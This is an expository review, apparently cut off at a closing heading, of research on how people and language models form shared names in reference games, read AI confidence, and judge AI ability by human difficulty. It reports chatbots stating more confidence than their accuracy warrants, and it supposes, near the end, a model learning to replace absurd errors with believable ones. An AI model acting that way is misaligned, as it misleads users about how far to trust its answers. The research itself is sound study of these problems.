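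Human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%. Pairs of two copies of GPT-5.2 started at 92% and fell to 77%. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy began at 85% and then fell by about 15 percentage points a round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy began lower than in any other combination and did not improve. Some of the decline had little to do with names, because after the first round GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which leads to errors however good the descriptions are. It also added new words to descriptions that had already worked. Some human matchers learned that asking GPT-5.2 for clarification didn't help and stopped asking, but they did not learn what its descriptions meant.

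The two teams agreed that mixed pairs do badly but disagreed about AI pairs. Members of both then worked together on *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran 40 basket games between copies of either GPT-5.2 or the newer GPT-5.5. In half of the games, they prompted the model to be "concise but informative", as in the basket study. In the other half, they told it to use one or two words in later rounds, as in the Humanlike prompt.

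With the first prompt, the models stayed wordy. GPT-5.5 used about 710 words a round and GPT-5.2 about 1,250. The second prompt cut these totals by 76% for GPT-5.5 and 63% for GPT-5.2. By the last round, GPT-5.5 described all 12 baskets in about 33 words, with labels such as "tall cylinder", and placed 97.5% of them correctly. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the prompt, rather than the baskets or the model version, explains the difference between the earlier studies.

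That conclusion holds for length. The earlier studies did not really disagree about length, since GPT-5 had not shortened its tangram descriptions until a prompt told it to. The conclusion explains the falling accuracy less well, because accuracy stayed high under both prompts. The joint study also let the models see the pictures from all earlier rounds, as Jones and colleagues had done, while the first basket study had shown each round's picture only once. A model that can't look back at earlier pictures has trouble connecting an old description to a basket. This may be why accuracy fell in the first basket study, although the joint study did not vary access to earlier pictures separately.

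Two copies of a model may use the same words without having agreed on anything. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, had 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies play a tangram game and compared them with 42 human pairs. To test whether shared words came from the partners' history, they built artificial pairs by matching rounds from separate games in which different players described the same figure at a similar stage. Among people, the overlap was much higher between real partners than in the artificial pairs. Among GPT-5 copies, it was equally high in both, so even copies that had never played together used nearly the same wording. The GPT-5 pairs also used more words, averaging about 129 a round against 21 for people.

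On this evidence, two copies of GPT-5 share a habit rather than a convention, since each would have used the same words anyway. Jones and colleagues have a partial answer to this. Their AI pairs got only 56% right in the first block, so a common style was not enough for understanding, and something in the game must have raised the figure to 99%. But a matcher that has seen the answer, and then receives almost the same long description again, could look up which figure it went with last time. The pair would then succeed through feedback and memory, without ever choosing between possible names. Other models have done less well. *TRACE* cites a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell in which pairs of five other models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no convention formation comparable to that of people.

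### Training a model to be brief and understood

If a model has no reason of its own to save words, training can supply one. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, did this with Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They had one copy of the model, the speaker, play games with four pictures against another, the listener. For each target the speaker produced four descriptions, and the listener made a guess from each. The researchers then took the shortest description that had led to a correct guess, *t*\*, and paired it with every other description *t* that was longer or had failed:

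{(*t*\*, *t*) : |*u*(*t*)| > |*u*(*t*\*)| or *l*(*t*) ≠ *c*(*t*)}

Here |*u*(*t*)| is the number of words in the description, *l*(*t*) is the listener's guess and *c*(*t*) is the target. Training adjusted the speaker to prefer the first description in each pair. None of the training games showed how people shorten their descriptions.

The trained model then described pictures to human listeners. During a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and listeners' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster as the game went on. A version trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% during the game. The researchers tested a version trained only for brevity with a model as listener, and its accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. Training for both goals pushes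 the model to shorten its messages while keeping the words the listener needs.

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained models on examples of human conversation from 2,000 television scripts. They picked out places where a character mentions something a second time with a shorter phrase. The models learned to prefer the shorter phrase there, but the full phrase at the first mention, when the listener could not yet know what the short one meant. The models then played a game in which they had to describe everyday objects, such as a dustpan, without naming them. Over six repetitions, Gemma's messages shrank by 26% and a Llama model's by 14%, while accuracy rose. Human speakers' messages were still shorter by the end, at about 17 characters against Gemma's 31. The listener in this game was another model, so the result doesn't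 show that people would find the short descriptions easy to follow.

The human speakers in these comparisons were a selected group. Hua and colleagues left out the 35.5% of speakers whose wording kept changing, and suspected that they had misunderstood the instructions. Vaduguru and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 of their 42 human speakers. People commonly settle on a short name, but many don't, so a chatbot that rewords everything is behaving as some people do.

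In Vaduguru and colleagues' games, the model always described the pictures and the person chose among them. People learned to understand the model's names, but the model never had to understand or adopt theirs, which is where GPT-5 seems to have failed. Four pictures are also easier to tell apart than ten. So training for both success and brevity can produce a code that people learn to read, at least when the model does all the describing. Feedback after every round was not enough for people and GPT-5 to build a code as good as the one two people build, even though both players wanted the same result and saw every mistake immediately. The newest model that people played with in these studies was GPT-5.2, and later models may do better.

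Naming figures is a narrow form of interpretation. Any name works if the matcher picks the right figure, and a player who misunderstands the name finds out within seconds. When a chatbot marks an answer "90% sure", no program reveals the correct answer afterwards. Agreeing on how to use the phrase would not help the user much either, because the user and the chatbot could use it consistently for months while only 70% of the answers marked this way were right.

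## Reading a model's stated confidence

Most chatbot replies don't include a confidence percentage, so users judge an answer by its wording, explanation and even length, and they tend to overestimate how reliable it is. People who get feedback after every answer can learn within minutes to adjust for an AI's overconfidence. But ordinary use seldom provides such feedback, and a model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

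### How reliable an answer sounds

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how confident models and people were in the models' answers. Model confidence was the probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer, which chatbots don't normally show. Human confidence was a person's estimate, after reading the model's reply, of how likely the answer was to be right. For multiple-choice exam questions, the researchers used the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 assigned to the options A to D. For short trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

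In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers, along with whatever explanation the model produced by default. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into bins by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy. This is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₘ (|*Bₘ*| / *N*) × |conf(*Bₘ*) − acc(*Bₘ*)|

Here *Bₘ* is the set of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, conf is the average confidence in the bin, and acc is the share of its answers that are right. If people are 90% sure of the answers in a bin and 60% of those answers are right, the bin has an error of 30 percentage points.

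The calibration gap is the difference between people's error and the model's. People's error was much larger for all three models. For GPT-3.5 it was about 29 points, whether people rated their own knowledge of the topic high or low. On the multiple-choice questions, it came mainly from people overestimating how likely answers were to be right.

Someone can overrate every answer and still tell which are more likely to be right. The researchers measured this ability with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's AUC and people's.

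| Model and questions | AUC of model confidence | AUC of human confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The researchers chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overrated these answers for that reason alone. The choice of questions does less to explain the discrimination gap, because people and models judged the same answers.

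A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the models' explanations. They began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and each came in a long version, a short version and one without reasons. Across participants, each question appeared about equally often in every style, so the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right. People's confidence still rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the versions without reasons, which were typically nine words long.

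Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed, so people had understood "I am not sure" well enough. The default explanations misled them because they gave too little sign of when the model's confidence was low. Yet the matched wording did not lead people to choose better answers on the multiple-choice questions, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to correct it.

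The meaning of a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted them to include phrases such as "I think" or "it's definitely". When GPT-4o expressed near-certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% to 18% of the time in the other languages.

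The researchers then showed bilingual speakers the beginnings of answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese, but this did not make people more careful, because they were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, where hedging is the norm, than in English.

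Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk of relying on a wrong answer by multiplying the reliance rate by the error rate. For GPT-4o, this gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. They did not observe this combined risk directly. The error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions, and multiplying them assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. Relying on an answer that is right 89% of the time can also be sensible, even if its wording expresses more confidence than that.

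Models seldom add such phrases unless a prompt asks for them, and people rely even more on plain answers than on strongly worded ones. So in everyday use, the most common sign of confidence is probably the lack of a hedge.

### Fifty answers with feedback

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether practice can correct a misreading of stated confidence. They recruited 200 people online for a task that took about nine minutes. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's prediction of which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the prediction was correct, learned immediately whether their judgement was right, and earned a cent if it was. The program showed equal numbers of each colour, so only the confidence figure could help participants judge the prediction.

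The AI was right half the time for every participant, but the researchers randomly assigned each one to one of four mappings from confidence to accuracy. They drew the confidence figures from bell curves on the log-odds scale, where a probability *p* becomes log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). In every mapping, the centres of the curves for right and wrong answers were two units apart. The table converts these centres back into percentages.

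| Mapping | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI began by accepting 62% of its wrong answers and ended by accepting 19%. The reversed mapping, in which high confidence meant error, was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted anyone with 60% accuracy or less over the last 20 trials as a non-learner. By that measure, 44% of the people with the reversed mapping were non-learners, compared with less than 15% of those with each of the other mappings.

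To explain the learning, they modelled how a participant turns the stated confidence *c* into a perceived accuracy *v*:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The intercept *b* is the participant's baseline trust, and the slope *w* is their sensitivity to the figure. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every figure at face value, while someone with *w* = 0 ignores it. After each trial, the participant compares *v* with the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference δ = *g* − *v* changes both parameters:

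*b* → *b* + α_b × δ

*w* → *w* + α_w × δ × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The learning rates α_b and α_w control the size of the change. Each has one value for trials where the AI was right and another for trials where it was wrong.

On average, participants started with about *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39, so a stated confidence of 80% gives 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.39 = 1.56, which converts to a perceived accuracy of about 83%. Suppose the answer is wrong and both learning rates are 0.18, the middle of the range that Li and Steyvers assumed before fitting the model. The error δ is −0.83, so *b* falls to 0.45 and *w* to 0.48. The participant would now read a stated 80% as about 75%.

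The rates actually estimated for wrong answers from the overconfident AI were 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*. These also lower the reading of a stated 80% to about 75%, but they reduce baseline trust much more. The reading of a stated 50%, which depends only on *b*, falls from 65% to 55%, whereas it falls only to 61% when both rates are 0.18. A confident mistake therefore made people more suspicious of all the AI's answers, not just the confident ones.

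By the last trial, *b* had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident AI, while *w* had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in all but the reversed condition. Someone with *b* = −1.9 and *w* = 2.8 reads a stated 80% as 88% and a stated 60% as 32%. People who used the overconfident AI had learned to rely on its highest figures and reject middling ones, which is more specific than general distrust.

With the reversed mapping, learners ended with an average *w* of −2.15, meaning they treated high confidence as a warning. Non-learners ended close to zero, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not begun to treat it as a bad one. When the AI was wrong, learners adjusted *w* about 30 times as fast as non-learners.

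The task was easier than judging a real chatbot, because the confidence figures separated right and wrong answers almost perfectly (the curves imply an AUC above 0.99). In the overconfident condition, an answer marked 60% was right about 1% of the time and one marked 80% about 95%, so participants only had to find a cut-off between them. The experiment shows that people can quickly learn to reinterpret a highly informative signal, but not how well they would do with a weak one.

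### When nobody marks the answers

Feedback is much rarer in ordinary use. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, examined what happens without it. In two experiments with 126 people each, participants decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

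In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without feedback. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most thought its confidence was about right, and they trusted it as much as others trusted the calibrated AI. In 30 further tasks, they accepted wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for those with the calibrated AI. Advice from the overconfident AI raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, while advice from the calibrated AI raised it by 11.9.

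In the second experiment, the researchers told participants before practice how the AI's confidence compared with its accuracy, and gave them feedback after each practice task. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and acceptance of wrong advice fell to 32%. But participants also rejected more correct advice, so the AI raised their accuracy by only 8.0 points, which was not significantly better than in the first experiment. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence figures, although the AI was as accurate as before.

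Li and colleagues did not test the warning and the feedback separately. The warning probably produced most of the effect, because ten answers are too few to reveal a ten-point difference. A user would need to check about 64 answers marked 80% for a ten-point shortfall in accuracy to be twice the standard error.

Few chatbot users keep such records, and they don't check answers at random. Someone who checks only the replies that sound doubtful will miss the confident mistakes, which are what Li and Steyvers' participants learned most from. Feedback can also arrive after the user has forgotten how sure the reply sounded.

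Confidence expressed in words is also hard to interpret. In Li and Steyvers' model, learning to interpret confidence means adjusting *w*, which requires a signal that varies. If every reply is a plain statement, a user can learn how often the chatbot is right overall, but can't use stated confidence to tell which replies are more reliable. If the wording varies, the user has to work out whether "likely", "I believe" and "almost certainly" mark real differences in accuracy, usually from only a few examples of each.

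### Whether the figures carry information

A user can ask a chatbot for a percentage, but practice can't extract more information from the figure than it contains. In the best recent models it contains a fair amount. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They scored the figures with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

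*B* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can get a low (better) score even if its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. It scored 0.103, which means its confidence tended to be higher for right answers. Some of that tendency may reflect differences between types of question, since a quarter of the questions were about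 practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

The same stated confidence can correspond to different accuracy in different models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports an audit in which several models answered 102 questions about charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 89%. A user who had learned to trust 98% from GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen more than five times as many errors after switching to Gemini.

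The meaning of stated confidence can also change with the task. *ConfidenceBench* puts Gemini 3.1 Pro among the best models, but *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence when they were wrong about an author's age. DeepSeek V4's figures hardly varied. Across the six models, stated confidence was a much better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. This was one narrow task, and a single persistent error could produce such a pattern. Still, higher confidence in wrong answers resembles Li and Steyvers' reversed mapping, which many people failed to learn even with constant feedback.

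One explanation for these weak links is that stated confidence tracks a model's willingness to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUC 0.16 higher on average.

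That could happen even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness, as long as the model withheld answers whenever the estimate fell below some threshold. To test this in the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the models' answer probabilities explained. What remained still predicted the decision to withhold (a median AUC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In these models, numerical stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the answer probabilities.

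An earlier experiment supports the link between confidence and the decision to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity associated with confidence in Google's Gemma 3. The model withheld 66.5% of answers under the strongest reduction and 7.0% under the strongest increase. If stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to stand by an answer, asking "are you sure?" may just measure that readiness again.

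Some models contain better information about their accuracy than they state. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three small open models. In one, they found a pattern of internal activity that closely tracked how often the model got a question right (a correlation of 0.80). A second pattern, which tracked the model's stated confidence, was almost unrelated to the first. When the model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the two patterns pointed in opposite directions. Adjusting stated confidence to match the internal signal of accuracy improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Ordinary users can't make that adjustment, and the models were much smaller than those behind the main chatbots. Small models may be particularly poor at stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency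 into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

### Whether human raters made models sound sure

A common explanation for chatbots' overconfidence is that human raters prefer confident answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second program called a reward model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This preference would therefore teach the chatbot to sound confident. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause of the explanations that misled their participants.

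The evidence is strongest for the reward model as a source of overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models favoured high confidence scores regardless of the quality of the answer, and that training with these reward models tended to make models state more confidence. A review, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), describes a similar bias in how reward models score wording. They scored plain statements above those with phrases of certainty, and gave hedged statements negative scores.

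A reward model's preferences may differ from the raters' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how models that predict human preferences respond to features such as length, and found that they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the raters' data. So even if raters only slightly prefer confident answers, training might produce a very confident chatbot.

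Training after the initial stage seems to raise stated confidence. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, the untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B never averaged above 52% stated confidence on any set of questions, while the version tuned to follow instructions averaged about 88%. That tuning involves more than raters' preferences, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of those preferences. However, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites a 2023 study in which numerical stated confidence became better calibrated after training on human feedback.

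Other causes could produce overconfidence even if raters had no such preference. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, because a guess is sometimes correct. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it produces text that fits that answer and so sounds assertive. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflated confidence in the models it examined to a small set of internal components, but does not establish how much later training strengthened them.

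The claim about raters is therefore plausible but only partly established. It has some support from Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people think longer and more confident explanations are more likely to be right. If raters judge answers the same way, models are trained partly on the same misreading of confidence that users later make.

Developers can change the reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* reports two modified training methods that reduced calibration error while performance stayed comparable. Such a change would help new users immediately, but someone who has learned to read a stated 90% as 75% would underrate a better-calibrated model until they noticed that it was right more often than they expected.

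## Judging a model by what humans find hard

When people can't rely on a stated confidence figure, they may judge a model by what they have seen it do. ChatGPT once miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which looked like proof of low ability because almost no adult would make that mistake. It had also passed an exam from a Wharton MBA course, which looked like proof of high ability. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this way of judging "human projection", in which people assume that whatever predicts human performance, such as how hard people find a task, also predicts an AI's.

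Projection misleads people when an AI makes errors where a person would not. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI performance as uneven, with areas of competence and areas of error that users can't locate at first. As a result, a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use well. Researchers often call the edge of such uneven ability a "jagged frontier".

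### Ability, difficulty and projection

Dreyfuss and Raux start from a model of ability like the ones examiners use to score standardised tests. It gives every agent, human or AI, an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, each on a single scale. The chance of success, *p*(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that success on a hard task is the best evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task the best evidence of low ability. For a stronger agent θ₂ and a weaker agent θ₁, this means that

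*p*(θ₂, δ) / *p*(θ₁, δ) rises as δ rises, and

(1 − *p*(θ₁, δ)) / (1 − *p*(θ₂, δ)) falls as δ rises.

(The paper prints the condition for failures the other way round, which would contradict its own predictions.)

Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong pupil solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 80% and 15%. Bayes' rule then gives the teacher's belief after a single answer:

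| What the teacher sees | How often a strong pupil does this | How often a weak pupil does this | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 80% | 55% |
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 85% | 32% |

The teacher learns a lot from an easy failure or a hard success, and much less from the other two results. This is sound reasoning about pupils. To apply it to an AI, though, people need to know which tasks are hard for the AI, and Dreyfuss and Raux assume that they partly substitute human difficulty:

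δ̃ = λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A

Here δ_H is the task's difficulty for humans, δ_A is its difficulty for the AI, and δ̃ is how difficult the person thinks it is for the AI. The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, the person judges how difficult a task is for the AI entirely by how difficult it is for humans.

Projection can be rational. If someone has only a vague impression of which tasks are hard for an AI, how hard those tasks are for humans may be the best starting point. Dreyfuss and Raux show that sensibly combining that impression with human difficulty produces the same formula, with a larger λ when the impression is vaguer.

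### Predicting ChatGPT's marks in school mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict whether an AI would succeed. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for people, and it failed about a fifth of the problems no matter how hard people found them.

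In the main experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's success on ten problems each, and another 222 predicted the success of a randomly chosen person. Participants first tried each problem themselves and could earn a bonus for accurate predictions. Those assessing ChatGPT gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones.

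Participants' predicted performance fell about half as steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT as for a person. They may have only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, but they also expected it to be better at mathematics overall, which flattens the slope. Among the tenth of participants most optimistic about other people, Dreyfuss and Raux found nearly the same slope for humans as for ChatGPT. People may therefore have projected more fully than the first comparison suggests.

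Participants then saw how ChatGPT, or the person, had done on one further problem, and revised a prediction about a different, difficult one. The regression results imply that after a success, predictions rose about 13 percentage points more if 87% of people fail the solved problem than if 7% do. After a failure, predictions fell about 5 points less if the failed problem was hard. Both differences are in the direction the ability model predicts, though how hard people find a problem gave almost no information about how this version of ChatGPT would do on it.

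### How a wrong model can keep its hold

A single answer is very little evidence, but a person who uses an AI for months sees many. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore asked what someone would come to believe after many results if they never stopped projecting human difficulty onto the AI. They used the Berk-Nash equilibrium, which the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016 to describe people who learn with a mistaken model of their environment.

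Two conditions define it. The person's action is the best one given what they believe, and their belief is the one, of those their model allows, that best fits the results of that action. If the model leaves out the truth, the person settles on the belief that fits least badly. That belief remains the best available fit as more results of the same kind come in, so experience never changes it.

In one of their experiments, for example, people succeed on 78% of easy tasks and 23% of hard ones, while the AI succeeds on 66% of both. A manager with ten tasks of each kind could give each kind to people or to the AI.

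| Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Expected successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| People | AI | 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 |
| AI | AI | 6.6 + 6.6 = 13.2 |
| People | People | 7.8 + 2.3 = 10.1 |
| AI | People | 6.6 + 2.3 = 8.9 |

The best choice is to give the easy tasks to people and the hard ones to the AI. But suppose the manager projects fully (λ = 1), knows how well people do, and links ability to success with the logistic curve common in educational testing:

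*p*(θ, δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

If human ability is 0, the human success rates put the easy tasks at δ = −1.27 and the hard ones at δ = 1.21. What the manager concludes about the AI depends on the work it gets:

- With only the hard tasks, it succeeds on 66%, where people manage 23%. The manager infers an ability of 1.87, which implies 96% success on easy tasks, and so hands those over too.
- With only the easy tasks, it succeeds on 66%, where people manage 78%. The manager infers an ability of −0.60, which implies 14% success on hard tasks, and stops using the AI.
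- With all the tasks, no single ability produces 66% on both kinds. The best fit is 0.90, which implies 90% on easy tasks and 42% on hard ones. Both figures are above the human rates, so the manager keeps using the AI for everything.
- With no tasks, the AI produces no results, and a manager who thinks poorly of it never finds out otherwise.

Dreyfuss and Raux give a general proof that, under full projection, the only stable outcomes are using the AI for everything and not using it at all. Not using the AI is always an equilibrium. Using it for everything is an equilibrium if its overall results are good enough compared with people's. Splitting the work between people and the AI is never an equilibrium, even when a split is best.

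The theory assumes that the manager considers only which level of ability fits the AI best, and never whether a single scale of ability makes sense for an AI. A real manager who expected 90% on the easy tasks and kept seeing 66% might start to question the scale. In this example, though, using the AI for everything produces only 1.2 fewer successes per 20 tasks than the best split, so a manager who never counts the easy tasks separately may see no reason to change. Never using the AI produces 4.3 fewer successes, but a manager who does this has no AI results to compare.

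### Sixty choices between a person and an AI

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the theory using the same success rates. Participants saw 60 mathematics problems, 30 with a blue border (easy for people) and 30 with a green one (hard for people). For each problem they chose either a random person or the AI, learned whether their choice had succeeded, and earned three cents if it had. At the end they chose either a person or the AI to do ten more problems of each colour, for a larger bonus.

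The researchers varied only how they presented the AI. For 59 participants, it was "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, it was a "black box", described without reference to humans. The researchers expected the humanlike version to encourage projection.

With Morgan, 34% of participants gave the AI all the problems in the final decision, compared with 15% with the black box. Fewer participants chose the best split with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

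These figures come from a second round of the experiment. In the first round, which had 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it did not increase the share who chose the best split. Many participants had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so in the second round the researchers labelled the blue problems "grade school" and the green ones "high school". The finding about better decisions therefore comes from 117 people who saw labels that made the difference in difficulty obvious.

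The experiment doesn't show that humanlike features alone caused the difference. The phrase "black box" invites caution, and participants began with lower expectations of the AI under that name. The difference remained when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for those expectations. They also found that participants' final estimates of the AI's success on easy and hard problems were unrelated for the black box but tended to rise and fall together for Morgan. That fits weaker projection for the black box, but they assumed λ itself and did not measure it.

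In both groups, most people found the split that full projection rules out. They had help that ordinary users lack, since a coloured border marked each problem as one of two types, which made it easy to keep separate counts. Even so, the feedback on easy problems was weak. Someone who gave half of the 30 easy problems to people and half to the AI would see a 12-point difference on average, with a standard error of about 16 points, so the AI would often seem to be the better choice. Giving the AI all 30 would cost about 11 cents in lost bonuses. The gap on hard problems was 43 points, which is much easier to notice. Some of the participants who gave the AI everything may have had misleading results, although luck alone would not explain why there were more of them with Morgan.

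### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

People can also project onto a chatbot their sense of which misunderstandings are reasonable. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compared a user's question with a library of prepared questions and showed the answer to the closest match instead of composing its own. The website's staff had already checked these answers, so Dewey's typical error was to give a good answer to a different question.

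Someone who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on whether to install it in the front or the back, or advice on baby food. Neither answer helps, but a distracted person might give the first. The researchers searched real conversations for pairs like this, in which two users asked the same thing in different words and got equally useless answers. Other parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question that way.

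In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents read three conversations with useful answers, then two with useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable mistakes for about half the participants and unreasonable ones for the rest. Unreasonable mistakes reduced participants' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones, and their trust by 75% more. Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 39% of those who saw unreasonable mistakes and 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, only 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about fifteen) used it.

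Dreyfuss and Raux argue that participants read too much into the strange mistakes, because parents rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful and Dewey did not match questions the way a human would. The argument is plausible, but they did not compare chatbots to check whether those that make stranger mistakes are also less accurate. Strange mistakes can also be easier for users to catch. A parent who asks about car seats and gets advice on baby food will notice immediately, but might miss a slightly wrong answer about car seats.

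In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that developers could account for these reactions in training, since some mistakes damage trust more than others. That would make a model's errors less surprising to users, but it could also make the errors harder to spot if the model learned to replace absurd ones with believable ones.

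### Why a more capable model can do worse in use

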